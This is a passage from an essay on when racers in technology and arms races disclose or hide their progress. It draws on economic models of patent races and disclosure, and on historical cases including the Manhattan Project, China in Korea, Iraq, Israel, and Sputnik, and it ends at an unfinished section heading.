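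A firm may even want its rival to make faster progress. According to Gill, De Fraja showed in 1993 that firms may share knowledge to encourage a rival's research if the loser of the race also benefits from the discovery. Suppose a firm gains 10 if it wins, 6 if its rival wins, and nothing if neither succeeds. Each firm has a 25% chance of winning. If publishing what it knows lowers the firm's own chance to 20% but raises its rival's to 60%, its expected gain rises from 4 to 5.6. Outsiders who saw only the publication could easily mistake it for an attempt to deter the rival.

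### Do announcements reduce rivals' research?

Evidence on whether rivals cut back is thin, partly because companies rarely say why they dropped a project. Several studies look instead at where firms choose to disclose. The discussion paper *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation* (Angenendt and Ganglmair, 2025) starts with a model of press releases about pending patents. These releases can reveal that an invention exists without explaining how it works.

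The follower in this model has two reasons to do its own research. If the leader has nothing, the follower might overtake it, and if the leader has an invention, the follower might avoid paying for a licence. An announcement removes the first reason. But it also makes the follower more hopeful about its own project, because similar projects tend to succeed or fail together. Angenendt and Ganglmair measure this similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. With the values in their illustration, an announcement stops the follower's research if the similarity is below about 0.64 and has no effect between 0.64 and 0.78. Above 0.78, it makes the follower start research it wouldn't otherwise have done. News that something is possible can therefore help a rival even when it contains no technical detail.

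Announcements also affect competition between the firms' current products. In some industries, a firm that learns its rival has become stronger cuts its own output, while in others it competes harder, for instance by lowering prices. The model predicts more announcements in industries where rivals cut output and where their research is less similar.

Angenendt and Ganglmair tested these predictions with 1,797 American press releases announcing pending patents between 2015 and 2021. At least one firm made such an announcement in 56 of the 159 industries where rivals tend to back off (35%), and in 45 of the 151 where they tend to fight back (30%). Announcements were also less common in industries where firms described their products in similar terms, which Angenendt and Ganglmair used as a stand-in for similar research. Both patterns held after accounting for the share of very small firms.

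These results fit the theory, but the 5-point gap is modest and the study doesn't measure what rivals did next. Industries with more small firms also had more announcements, which suggests that some companies were trying to attract investors.

*Deterrent Disclosure* (Glaeser and Landsman, 2019) comes closer to measuring rivals' reactions. It covers 206,636 successful patent applications by public companies in the United States. The patent office normally publishes an application after 18 months or when it makes its decision, but the applicant can ask for earlier publication. Firms in more competitive industries published sooner, and a one-standard-deviation rise in industry concentration went with a delay of just over three months. To test whether competition was the cause, Glaeser and Landsman looked at changes in import tariffs. Firms published later when tariffs rose, which protected them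 from foreign competitors, and sooner when tariffs fell.

Earlier publication was also more strongly associated with competitors' products becoming less similar to the firm's own. Glaeser and Landsman take this as a sign of deterrence, since firms that wanted to license their inventions would expect products to become more alike. But a competitor that moves to a different product may have moved its researchers too, rather than cut its research.

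As Gill's model would suggest, firms disclosed later when they faced more competitors working on the same technology. Glaeser and Landsman distinguish these technology competitors from product competitors, which sell to the same customers. Apple and Intel, for example, patented similar technology but didn't compete in selling semiconductors. Technology competitors can make more use of a published patent, while product competitors have more reason to stay out of the market after seeing one.

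A 2014 study by James, which Glaeser and Landsman cite, found that communications equipment firms patented more when a competitor disclosed research, but pharmaceutical firms patented less. This may be because equipment makers can build on each other's work more easily, while a drug patent leaves less room for a second firm. But patent counts are an imperfect measure of research, because a firm may do just as much research and keep the results secret.

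Firms in a race may also disclose early because they are rushing to file before someone else does, not because they want to deter rivals. Hopenhayn and Squintani cite a survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories that found firms were slower to disclose when they weren't competing for a patent. This is less of a problem for Glaeser and Landsman, because the firms in their study had already filed and were choosing only when to publish.

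Laws that force firms to publish could answer part of the question, since firms don't choose when such laws take effect. But they aren't a good test of Gill's model, because forced publication gives rivals the technical knowledge without showing that the firm cared enough to disclose it voluntarily.

### Rivals that won't quit

A company that quits Gill's race loses what it has already spent, but it is no worse off if the leader then succeeds. A great power that gives up on a new weapon, however, may leave its main rival as the only state that has it. In the first worked example, suppose being left without the technology would reduce the follower's payoff by 0.1, a tenth of the most that a product can be worth. The follower's threshold would fall from one-third to 2(0.4 − 0.1)/0.6 − 1 = 0, so every follower would continue, whatever the leader disclosed. A large company that thinks it can't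 survive without a technology might behave the same way.

Gill also assumes that a product is worth less when both firms have one. This is reasonable for two similar airliners, but a second nuclear arsenal may be worth nearly as much to its owner as the first, because it deters the other side. With a development cost of 0.4, no follower quits once *α* reaches 0.8, even if being left behind does it no extra harm.

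The follower in Gill's model also makes a single, final decision, whereas a government can cut a programme this year and restart it after the next election or its rival's next test. Defensive publication is little use against a government, because a patent office can't stop a state from building a weapon that its own scientists have designed.

If a rival is certain to stay, a leader in Gill's model has no reason to disclose anything, because disclosure can't drive the rival out and may help it. A demonstration might still slow down a rival that was far behind and had other uses for the money. But in Kocourek's model, the same demonstration would speed up a rival that had already made the breakthrough in secret, and the state making the demonstration might not know how far its rival had got.

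## When does hiding a lead pay?

A leader that can't drive its rival out of the race may help the rival by revealing its progress. The rival can gain technical knowledge, learn that the technology is possible, or speed up out of fear. How much the leader can safely reveal depends on which of these risks it faces.

In Gill's model, the spillover is the technical help that disclosure gives rivals. A laboratory can avoid most of it by announcing its result but not its method.

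Revealing a lead doesn't deter a rival whose main doubt is whether the result is possible at all. Suppose a project would cost a rival 30 and pay 100 if it succeeded, even in second place. The rival thinks there is a 50% chance that the technology can work and, if so, a 40% chance that its own engineers would succeed. Its expected revenue is 20, less than the cost, so it doesn't start. Once another racer shows that the technology works, the rival's expected revenue rises to 40, so it starts.

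In early 1939, after scientists in Berlin had split the uranium atom, the physicist Leo Szilard wanted to hide any evidence that splitting it released neutrons. These neutrons could split more atoms and keep a chain reaction going. Borpujari (2021), in *Open Secrecy and Social Capital in Technological Innovation*, quotes Szilard's recollection that "this fact should be kept secret from the Germans."

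A rival may also speed up without learning anything technical, as the United States did after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957. Whether a rival speeds up or gives up depends partly on whether it can still overtake. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower won't compete unless it can jump ahead, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. In a 1985 model by Harris and Vickers, competitors quit as soon as one firm gets ahead, but Hopenhayn and Squintani note in *Preemption Games with Private Information* (2011) that this no longer happens when firms are unsure how long each step will take. A leader therefore has more reason to hide from a rival that is close behind or is trying a different method that could suddenly succeed.

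### When a rival switches to a quicker method

A rival can sometimes finish sooner without spending more, by giving up the search for a better method and using the one it has. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models this choice. Two firms race to develop a product, and the first to finish takes the whole prize. Each can divide its effort between developing the product with an existing technology and searching for a faster one. In the race for a COVID-19 vaccine, for example, AstraZeneca used viral vectors, which doctors had already used against Ebola, while Moderna used messenger RNA, which nobody had yet put to practical use.

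To illustrate, suppose two firms are racing to develop a vaccine, which takes 10 months on average with the existing technology. Finding a new technology takes 5 months on average, and developing the vaccine with it takes another 2. The times are random, so a firm using the slower technology sometimes wins. Finding and using the new technology saves 3 months on average, so both firms start by searching for it.

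Now suppose Firm A finds the new technology, and Firm B learns of it. If B keeps searching, it has a 2 in 7 chance of finding the technology before A finishes, and then an even chance of finishing first, so it would win about 14% of the time. It would win about 17% of the time by going back to the existing technology, so it gives up the search. Kim and Poggi call this a *fall-back* strategy.

In general, B should keep searching only if the monthly rate at which A is likely to finish is below

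months saved by the new route / (months to find the technology × months to develop with it)

Here the limit is 3/(5 × 2), or 0.3. A firm with the new technology finishes at a rate of 0.5 a month, which is above the limit, so B falls back. If the search took only 3 months, the limit would be about 0.83, and B would keep searching whatever it knew about A. If the search took 7.5 months, the limit would be about 0.03, and neither firm would start searching.

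If A hides its discovery, B keeps searching for something A already has. B may suspect this, but it reasons that A would probably have finished already if it had the new technology. In the example, B is therefore never more than 40% sure, which isn't enough to make it fall back.

A could instead patent the technology and sell B a licence. Suppose the prize is 100 and racing costs each firm 1 a month. If B takes the licence, both firms use the new technology and expect to gain 98 between them. But B now knows that A has the technology, so it could refuse the licence, fall back on the old technology and expect to gain 15. A therefore has to leave B at least 15 and can expect at most 83 for itself. If A hides the technology, the race takes longer and the firms expect to gain only 96.6 between them, but B's share falls to 12.6. That leaves A with 84, so A does better by hiding the technology.

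With a prize of 40, A would expect 33 from licensing and 32.6 from hiding. Hiding raises A's expected share of the prize from 83% to 86%, which is worth more when the prize is larger. Licensing shortens the race and saves costs, but the saving doesn't grow with the prize. In the example, hiding is better once the prize is more than 58 times the monthly cost of racing.

B might also find the same technology later, patent it and stop A from using it. Patent law sometimes protects A through a *prior-use defence*, which lets a firm keep using an invention it already had when someone else patented it. The figure of 58 applies when this defence always succeeds. If it succeeded 90% of the time, firms that expected each other to patent would keep doing so until the prize reached 98 times the monthly cost. If it succeeded 75% of the time or less, they would patent however large the prize was.

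Secrecy slows the whole race. In the example, the race takes an average of 4.2 months when firms hide their discoveries, compared with 3.5 months with licensing.

Earlier economists mostly explained secrecy by the fear of copying. Kim and Poggi leave copying out, so their firms hide only to stop the rival from adjusting its plans. They cite a 2023 model by Chatterjee and colleagues in which rivals can copy a disclosed discovery, and large final prizes also discourage disclosure in that model. But when the prize is 100, A gains only 1 by hiding, so even a small cost of secrecy could change its decision. If A could not sell a licence, it would expect only about 82 after revealing its discovery. A government therefore has more reason to hide, since it is unlikely to license a weapon to an enemy.

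### Deciding when to file a patent

Firms often must decide how long to improve an invention before they patent it. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, each firm's invention becomes more valuable in random jumps that only that firm can see. Research costs money throughout the race, and the first firm to file gets more than the other.

For example, suppose a firm's invention is worth 60 today. Another month of work costs 5 and has an even chance of raising the value to 100, so waiting is worth 75 on average, after the cost of the work, if the rival doesn't file first. If the rival files first, the firm is left with 10, or 5 after paying for the month's work. The firm should wait only if the chance of the rival filing first is below about 21%.

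If the firms can see each other's progress, each may file early because it expects the other to, and they end up patenting less valuable inventions. When progress is private, neither firm knows whether the other is about to file. Both still become more worried as time passes, and more willing to patent a less valuable invention, but only gradually. Hopenhayn and Squintani found that secrecy therefore makes the race last longer. This can benefit both firms. If the value of the winner's patent doesn't affect what the loser gets, competing firms file sooner than would maximise their joint profit, and secrecy reduces the difference.

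Stronger patents can delay disclosure. They make filing more rewarding, which encourages firms to file early, but they also make it more rewarding to improve the invention first. Suppose another month of research costs 5 and adds 8 to an invention's value, and there is no risk that the rival files first. A firm that can keep half of the value would gain 4 from the extra month, which is less than the research costs, so it files now. If a stronger patent lets it keep three-quarters, it would gain 6, so it waits.

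In Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, stronger patents lead firms to file later when research is expensive compared with developing the invention after filing, and earlier when development is the larger cost. Waiting lets a firm put off paying for development, but this matters less when the patent is worth more.

Hopenhayn and Squintani suggest that growing industrial espionage may help explain why patenting accelerated after the mid-1980s, because firms that fear leaks should file sooner. But the law also became more favourable to patents at about the same time, so the increase isn't strong evidence for their model.

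Hopenhayn and Squintani (2016), in *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure*, estimated the harm from filing patents too early by fitting a model to American seed companies in the late 1980s. In the model, the best research time for society was 43% longer than the companies took. Weakening patents raised welfare by 46%, but mostly because the industry could then support only two competing firms rather than four. With the number of firms unchanged, the gain was 5%. These estimates depend on how quickly a new seed gains value during research, which Hopenhayn and Squintani couldn't observe directly.

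### When one racer's results tell the other what a project is worth

A competitor may want to know when a rival fails as well as when it succeeds. *Information disclosure in preemption races* (Bobtcheff, Lévy and Mariotti, 2025) models several firms considering the same project, where only the first to invest can profit. None knows whether the project is good, and each runs its own tests, which may reveal that the project is bad.

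Suppose two firms start out 50% sure that the project is good. If it is bad, each firm's tests had a 50% chance of exposing that by now. A firm that knows only that its own tests have found no failure would be 67% sure the project is good. If the firms have to publish failures and neither has reported one, both are 80% sure.

If failures stay secret, a firm also has to consider why it might be able to invest first. Suppose two firms each plan to invest on the same day if they have found nothing wrong, and chance decides which one gets the project if both try. A firm is more likely to get the project if its rival has found a problem and secretly dropped out. If the firm's own research makes it 67% sure that the project is good, winning should lower that to 57%. Economists call this a *winner's curse*. If investing costs 60 and a good project pays 100, the firm would expect a profit at 67%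 but a loss at 57%.

Drug companies seem to learn from each other's failures. Bobtcheff and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Krieger, which found that companies were more likely to drop a project after a rival abandoned one based on similar technology, even though they had less reason to fear that the rival would beat them. A company that hides a failure may therefore leave its rival spending money on an idea that doesn't work.

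In the model, though, secrecy doesn't raise firms' profits if they are all equally secretive and the winner takes everything. Firms that share their failures learn faster, but they also invest sooner, and competition reduces their expected profits to zero either way. A firm gains an advantage when it discloses less than its rival, because it learns from the rival's failures and reveals few of its own. Bobtcheff and colleagues also found that total welfare is highest when firms differ most in how much they disclose. Rules that make every firm disclose more can therefore do harm, especially when competition is severe.

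### When research partners gain from secrecy

Even firms that share a technology and don't compete can benefit from keeping small discoveries secret for a while. In Curello (2021), *Incentives for Collective Innovation*, each firm divides its resources between using a shared technology and improving it. If using the technology earns a firm 10 a month, a month spent entirely on research costs it 10 in lost earnings. Sharing a small improvement that raises those earnings to 11 also raises the cost of research to 11, so the firms do less research. Each firm earns slightly more now but may miss larger improvements that its partners would have found later.

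Curello then lets firms hide their improvements and keep working on them. When earnings rise in proportion to the quality of the technology, there is an equilibrium in which firms work in secret until one has an improvement large enough to disclose, and research then stops. The secrecy is wasteful because several firms may make the same improvement, and nobody can use it while it is secret. But if there are enough firms and the size of discoveries is uncertain enough, firms still do better than if they had to disclose everything immediately.

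This reason for secrecy applies to partners rather than rivals, because a leader in a race would usually be pleased if its disclosure made other firms do less research.

### What hiding costs

A racer that hides its lead can also lose support from outsiders. Investors can't reward a lead they don't know about, and good researchers may join a competitor that seems to be ahead. According to Borpujari, recruiters for the Manhattan Project, which built the American atomic bomb, told scientists only that it was a secret military project important to ending the war. Most of the scientists they approached agreed to come, but a company couldn't normally appeal to patriotism like this.

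The project told its most important partners more. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, wanted the chemical company du Pont to produce plutonium. Before du Pont agreed, eight of its key employees visited the project's Chicago laboratory and received all the available data. A company can also show its progress to investors in confidence, although anyone it tells might leak it.

Secrecy also hindered help from allies. In 1940 British scientists shared their uranium research with the United States, but Lyman Briggs, who led the American uranium committee, locked the reports in his safe. Mark Oliphant, one of the British group, discovered this when he visited in the summer of 1941. He then had to persuade the committee's members in person.

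Researchers in different groups of the Manhattan Project often couldn't discuss their work with each other. Robert Oppenheimer, later the scientific director at Los Alamos, had asked for a central laboratory to reduce the resulting "waste and frustration and error". The physicist Philip Abelson had found a working method of enriching uranium for the Navy, but the Navy and the Army, which ran the Manhattan Project, kept their results from each other. Abelson eventually passed word to Oppenheimer through a man he met in the balcony of a Washington theatre. The project used his method as a first step in enrichment, and its director, General Leslie Groves, later said that one of his greatest regrets was not seeing this possibility sooner.

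Secrecy could also be dangerous. Most workers at the Oak Ridge enrichment plant didn't know what they were making. The physicist Emilio Segrè got permission to visit because the plant was having trouble with a measurement, and he noticed that workers were handling chemical solutions unsafely. His colleague Richard Feynman later said that the plant would have blown up if no one had noticed.

Much of this evidence consists of participants' memories of a single project, which succeeded. It is hard to know how much faster a more open project would have been, or whether Germany would have learned something useful from it. Borpujari also cites research showing that firms very concerned with protecting their knowledge search less widely for outside ideas, but these firms may differ from others in other respects.

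### Choosing whether to hide

Whether a leader should hide its lead depends partly on how likely its rival is to quit on learning of it. Suppose a laboratory has a 60% chance of winning if it hides its lead. If it announces the lead and the rival quits, the laboratory is certain to win. If the rival stays, the laboratory's chance falls to 45%, because the announcement has helped or alarmed the rival. The laboratory should then announce only if the rival is more than about 27% likely to quit. If the announcement would also attract enough money and staff to keep the laboratory's chance at 50% when the rival stays, that threshold falls to 20%.

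Hiding is therefore most attractive against a rival that is able to continue and could make good use of what it learned. It is less useful if the rival already knows the technology is possible, or if the leader needs new investors to finish its work. Deterrence may be another reason to be open, since a state can't deter an attack with a weapon its enemy doesn't know about. Hidden capabilities also make restraint harder to sustain, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

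The secret also has to last long enough to be useful. In 1940 Szilard advised Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, to hold back a paper suggesting that ordinary uranium could be a source of plutonium. That summer Abelson and Edwin McMillan, who had been working on similar ideas at Berkeley, published their own paper. Neither Szilard nor Turner knew about it beforehand. Turner's silence achieved almost nothing, because other scientists were close to the same discovery and nobody had asked them to keep it secret.

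## What does a rival conclude from silence?

Turner's silence achieved little because other physicists published. Secrecy can also fail because rivals notice the silence and try to explain it. If they think a racer with good results would have revealed them, they will take silence as a sign of bad results.

### Why nearly everyone might disclose

Suppose racers' progress is scored from 0 to 100, and the scores are spread evenly. Each racer can prove its score without spending or losing anything, its rivals know this, and it wants them to think it is as far ahead as possible. If nobody discloses anything, rivals can only guess the average, 50. A racer at 80 would rather prove its score than be taken for a 50, and so would everyone else above 50. Their disclosures leave only racers between 0 and 50 silent, so rivals now assume a silent racer is at 25. Then everyone above 25 discloses, and the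 assumed score falls to 12.5. This continues until only a racer at 0 has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call the process *unravelling*.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes a salesman who can hide facts about his product but can't misreport them. The buyer assumes that anything left out is bad, so the salesman does best by revealing everything. Vagueness doesn't help him either. If he says only that the product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer should assume that it does no more than meet the standard. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman, who published his own version in 1981, with essentially the same argument.

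Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time for only some of the facts. The salesman then shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. If an AI company publishes five test scores, the lowest of them 70, a sceptical rival who knows that it ran 20 comparable tests should assume that the other 15 scores were 70 or lower.

### Why some racers stay silent anyway

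In Milgrom's model, the buyer can check even the statement "I have reported everything I know." A racer's rivals usually can't, so they don't know whether a silent laboratory is hiding a poor result or hasn't run the test yet. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) used this kind of uncertainty to explain why managers withhold information that would move their company's share price.

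Suppose there is an even chance that a racer has nothing it can prove, whatever its progress. These racers have to stay silent, and their average score is 50. Racers that do have proof disclose it only if their score is above some cutoff *t*, written as a fraction of 100. The average score of all silent racers is then (1 + *t*²)/(2(1 + *t*)). A racer exactly at the cutoff gains nothing either way, so its score must equal that average:

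*t* = (1 + *t*²)/(2(1 + *t*))

The solution is √2 − 1, so racers with proof stay silent if they score below about 41 out of 100. Out of 200 racers, 100 have no proof and average 50, and about 41 have proof but stay silent, with scores that average 21. Together these silent racers average about 41, so a racer with proof gains by revealing it only if its score is higher than that. A racer that could prove a score of 10 benefits from silence because rivals take it for a 41, but they also take a racer at 90 for a 41 if it has no proof.

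If the chance of having no proof is *q*, the cutoff is √*q*/(1 + √*q*). It is 24 when *q* is 10% and 9 when *q* is 1%, so even a small chance of an innocent explanation lets some weak racers hide their weakness by staying silent. In *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, Dye found that firms disclose more when investors are more likely to know whether the firm has any information. A leak that a laboratory has finished testing its new model could therefore push it to publish, even if the leak doesn't include the results.

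Disclosure can also harm the racer that discloses, as Robert Verrecchia showed in a 1983 model. Suppose every racer has proof of its progress, but showing it does as much harm as losing 10 points in rivals' eyes. A racer at 20 that discloses is left with 10. If everyone below 20 stays silent, rivals assume a silent racer is at 10, so a racer at 20 does equally well either way, and 20 is the cutoff. Harm equal to 25 points would raise the cutoff to 50, and at 50 points or more nobody would disclose.

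The silent racers in these examples are the weakest of those with proof. That changes if disclosure does the most harm to strong racers, as it can in Gill's model. In that model, a leader's silence may also deter a follower that suspects the leader is continuing. Suppose disclosure is free below 80, but racers above 80 would lose 60 by giving away a valuable method. Racers above 80 and racers below about 43 would then keep quiet. Nearly a third of the silent racers would come from the top fifth, so a rival that took silence as proof of failure would be seriously mistaken.

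### The missing physics papers

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, obtained some recent foreign scientific journals and found that they no longer carried articles on nuclear topics. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons, and he wrote to Stalin to recommend that the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb. The Nuclear Museum also says that he wrote in 1942 to Stalin and to Igor Kurchatov, who later led the Soviet bomb project.

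Flyorov had himself made an important discovery in 1940, when he and Konstantin Petrzhak found that uranium atoms sometimes split without any outside trigger. According to the physicist Herbert York, Kurchatov's colleague Igor Golovin believed that the complete lack of American reaction to the discovery had helped convince the Soviets that the United States was developing a bomb. York's account, quoted by JF Ptak Science Books, is second-hand, but it describes the same kind of inference.

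Silence was informative here because physicists had been publishing on fission until recently. Suppose Flyorov initially saw a 20% chance of an American bomb project, and that nuclear papers had a 90% chance of disappearing if there was one and a 10% chance if there wasn't. Their disappearance should have raised his estimate to 69%. But physicists were also leaving their laboratories for other war work. If that gave the papers a 50% chance of disappearing without a bomb project, his estimate should have risen only to 31%. The evidence for a bomb project would be stronger if papers on other areas of physics kept appearing, since a shortage of physicists should have affected those too.

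Wartime secrecy kept a good deal of American physics out of print, and APS News (2024) describes a 1946 statement that called for the release of this work. The secrecy may have protected technical details while revealing that American physicists had something to hide. To avoid revealing that, they would have had to keep publishing harmless fission papers or be secretive from the start.

The effect of Flyorov's letter is less clear. The army recalled him from the front in 1943, but Scientific Russia connects this with intelligence reports that confirmed the Western work, so Stalin's spies may well have mattered more than the missing papers.

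### Pretending to be weak

The unravelling argument usually fails if racers want their rivals to underestimate them. If racers could prove that they had *no more* than a certain amount, unravelling would run the other way. Racers below 50 would prove how little they had, rivals would then estimate a silent racer at 75, and eventually only the strongest would stay silent. But a racer can usually prove only that it has *at least* a certain amount. Like Sobel's pianist, a racer at 80 can perform as if it were at 30. A racer that really is at 30 therefore can't set itself apart, and its rivals have no easy way to expose feigned weakness. An AI developer has the same difficulty proving that its model can't do something.

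*Feigning Weakness* (Slantchev, 2010) uses China's entry into the Korean War as an example. In the autumn of 1950, American leaders were deciding whether to advance into North Korea and looking for signs that China would intervene. China had made threats, but it hadn't visibly mobilised its economy or prepared Beijing for air raids. In late November the American command estimated that no more than about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 United Nations troops, but China had secretly moved more than 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. They hid during the day, and officers could shoot anyone who moved when an aircraft passed overhead. General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive on November 24, which collapsed when the Chinese forces attacked.

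Under the usual theory of costly signals, if China was determined to fight, it should have shown its troops to deter the United States. Slantchev argues that China hid them because showing them would have made deterrence more likely to work but a war harder to win if deterrence failed. American aircraft could have bombed the troops on the road, and the United States could have sent a larger force.

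In his model, a challenger demands a share of a disputed prize, and a defender either accepts or fights, with or without extra preparation. Only the challenger knows whether it is strong. In an illustrative example, the prize is worth 100, a war costs each side 10, and extra preparation costs the defender another 20. The challenger's chances of winning in this example are as follows.

| Challenger | Defender unprepared | Defender prepared |
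|---|---|---|
| Strong | 80% | 50% |
| Weak | 30% | 20% |

Preparation is worth 30 against a strong challenger and 10 against a weak one, so the defender prepares only if it is more than 50% sure that the challenger is strong. Suppose it starts out 60% sure. In equilibrium, all the weak challengers and two-thirds of the strong ones demand 65, and the defender accepts. The other strong challengers demand 80. The defender refuses this demand 37.5% of the time and then fights fully prepared. Out of 100 challengers, 40 strong and 40 weak ones demand 65, so a defender that hears this demand should think there is a 50% chance that the challenger is strong. Weak challengers benefit from this doubt, since the defender would concede only 40 to one it knew was weak.

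In this example, a strong challenger settles peacefully for 65. With other numbers, it can gain more from fighting even a prepared defender than from having the smaller demand accepted. It then makes that demand only if the defender might refuse and be caught unprepared.

A larger advantage from surprise can make feigned weakness less common. If a strong challenger's chance of beating an unprepared defender rises from 80% to 90%, the defender prepares once it believes there is more than a one-in-three chance that the challenger is strong. The share of strong challengers that pretend to be weak then falls from two-thirds to one-third, because a more cautious defender is harder to fool.

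Slantchev acknowledges that his account of Korea leaves out the domestic politics of both countries, and that war may have been unavoidable by November. If so, China gave up little by hiding its troops. He disagrees both with historians who argue that China wanted to fight and with those who think that its threats were credible and the Americans wrongly dismissed them.

He also solves a version in which each side chooses how hard to fight. The side that is unsure of its opponent's strength fights harder the stronger it thinks that opponent is, as long as effort isn't too burdensome for it. A technology race works similarly if news of a rival's lead makes a racer speed up. But if the news would make the racer quit, a leader that feigns weakness only keeps a competitor in the race.

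### When nobody knows who is armed

A state may also want its enemies to remain unsure whether it has a weapon. Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, model a small power that may have built advanced weapons and can refuse inspections. It faces a big power that can be one of three types. A dove never attacks in their main equilibria, a hawk would attack even an armed state, and an opportunist would attack only if the small power is probably unarmed.

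Suppose an opportunist would gain 10 by attacking an unarmed state and lose 30 by attacking an armed one. It attacks only if the chance that the state is armed is below 25%. If 30% of the states that stay silent are secretly armed, the opportunist attacks none of them, so the unarmed 70% are safe from it too. This is usually called *deterrence by doubt*.

Doubt about which states are armed can also reduce the number that arm. Suppose a small power loses 100 if it is attacked, or 60 if it has weapons, and a weapons programme succeeds half the time. If big powers can see the result, and attack 60% of unarmed states and 10% of armed ones, the programme cuts the small power's expected loss from 60 to 33. If they can't see the result and attack 30% of the time regardless, the programme cuts the expected loss only from 30 to 24. A state whose programme would cost 20 would therefore start it in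 the first case but not in the second. States whose programmes would cost less than 6 would start them in either case, and because some would succeed, big powers that couldn't see the results would still be unsure which states were armed.

Hawks and doves act the same way whether or not the small power is armed, so ambiguity never hurts them, and it helps them when it leads fewer states to arm. Opportunists want to know whom they can safely attack, so they prefer ambiguity only if it discourages enough states from arming. This happens when weapons are expensive, but not so expensive that the small power would never build them. The small power may gain or lose from ambiguity, because doubt protects it if it is unarmed but may lead some opportunists to attack it by mistake if it is armed.

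An armed state could prevent such mistakes by inviting inspectors, and rivals would then infer that any state refusing inspection was unarmed. But in Baliga and Sjöström's model, a few small powers might share their weapons with terrorists, and inspectors can't tell which ones. These states value weapons most, so they have the most to gain from an inspection that would deter an attack. A big power that saw an unexpected display of weapons might therefore conclude that it was facing one of them, and attack. As a result, both armed and unarmed states refuse inspections. More accurate weapons inspections wouldn't solve this problem, because Baliga and Sjöström already assume that inspectors never make mistakes about weapons.

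The model also has an equilibrium in which armed states always invite inspectors, so a refusal shows that a state is unarmed. But the big power can't promise to leave an unarmed state alone, so every small power tries to arm. A demand for inspections can also lead small powers to try to arm. In a third equilibrium, some opportunists demand inspections, while doves and hawks send a conciliatory message that makes the small power less likely to arm. The message works only if hawks are rare enough for the small power to believe it.

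### Iraq before 2003

Iraq had chemical and biological weapons in the early 1990s but not by the end of the decade. Baliga and Sjöström think Saddam Hussein chose ambiguity in both periods. They cite a 2006 account by Woods, Lacey and Williamson, in which Saddam told his inner circle that Iraq had no such weapons but rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt. He thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

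However, Iraq let United Nations inspectors return in November 2002 and publicly denied having the weapons. By then it may have been trying to prove that it was unarmed, and failing because it had deceived inspectors before. Outsiders would have had trouble telling this apart from deliberate ambiguity. Baliga and Sjöström warn that leaders' motives are hard to determine in countries without a free press.

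The invasion of Iraq also fits Baliga and Sjöström's basic model poorly. In the model's ambiguous equilibrium, any power that attacks would also attack a state it knew was unarmed, but the American government justified the war by saying that Iraq had dangerous weapons. Baliga and Sjöström briefly describe a "tough dove", which would leave an unarmed state alone but attack one it knew was armed if it thought that state might be reckless. Ambiguity can protect an armed state from a tough dove, but an unarmed state would be safer if it could prove that it had no weapons.

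*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* offers another possible explanation. In its model, a state faces one adversary that is tempted to attack if the state is weak and another that is tempted to attack if it is becoming strong. For Iraq, these could have been Iran and the United States, respectively. An open inspection would have reassured the United States, but it would also have shown Iran that Iraq was weak.

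### Israel's nuclear policy

Israel has neither confirmed nor denied having nuclear weapons. Baliga and Sjöström quote a 2006 article by Myre that describes this policy as a way to deter enemies without making an explicit claim that could bring sanctions or encourage an arms race in the Middle East. They also cite a North Korean official who told visiting American scientists that if they reported that his country already had nuclear weapons, the United States might act against it.

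But most governments already believe that Israel has the weapons. *Baliga and Sjostrom on strategic ambiguity and arms proliferation* (2008), a note on a seminar at Columbia University, calls Israel the most puzzling case for this reason, since deterrence theory suggests a strong state should show its strength. Israel's silence can't be protecting it the way doubt protects an unarmed state. The silence probably matters more because it lets a neighbour that privately assumes Israel is armed leave its own policy alone. An official announcement might force that neighbour to respond.

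## What did Sputnik and nuclear tests do to the races they were part of?

Israel has avoided provoking its neighbours partly by never announcing its nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, by contrast, publicized its long-range rockets in the late 1950s. It publicly put a satellite into orbit, and its leaders then claimed to have large numbers of missiles that nobody could see. For about four years, the United States couldn't tell how much of the threat was real.

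### What Sputnik proved

On August 26, 1957, the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Most people had no way to check this. On October 4, the same type of rocket launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Amateur radio operators around the world could pick up its signal and confirm the launch for themselves.

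A satellite has to reach about 7.8 kilometres a second to stay in orbit, while a warhead needs roughly 7 to reach another continent. Sputnik therefore left little doubt that Soviet engines were powerful enough for the distance. It was much weaker evidence that the rocket would make a good weapon, because a satellite doesn't have to hit a target or survive the heat of falling back through the atmosphere. In the August missile test, the dummy warhead had broken up on the way down. A single launch also couldn't show how many rockets the Soviet Union had or how quickly it could fire them.

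The rocket, which Americans called the SS-6, was difficult to use as a weapon. It needed enormous support facilities, and the Soviets deployed it at only one operational location, according to Bird and Bird in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of essays and declassified documents from the CIA. Crews also couldn't keep the missile fueled for long.

President Eisenhower had known for years that a Soviet satellite was coming. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, quote an account that blames some of the public alarm on how little Americans knew about their own country's plans. Eisenhower learned much less from the launch than did a voter who had assumed that the United States was ahead in everything.

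The American response was large. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic weapons programmes that the United States started or accelerated at the same time. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) with initial funding of about $520 million. The National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) opened that October. Congress also authorised roughly $1 billion for student loans and for teaching science, mathematics and languages.

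NASA's share of federal spending reached about 4.4% in 1966, but Sputnik was only one cause of the increase. President Kennedy committed the country to a Moon landing in 1961, after the Soviet Union had put the first person into space. Much of the spending was also a response to a broader fear that Soviet science and education had overtaken America's, although launching a satellite couldn't prove that they had.

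### What Khrushchev claimed

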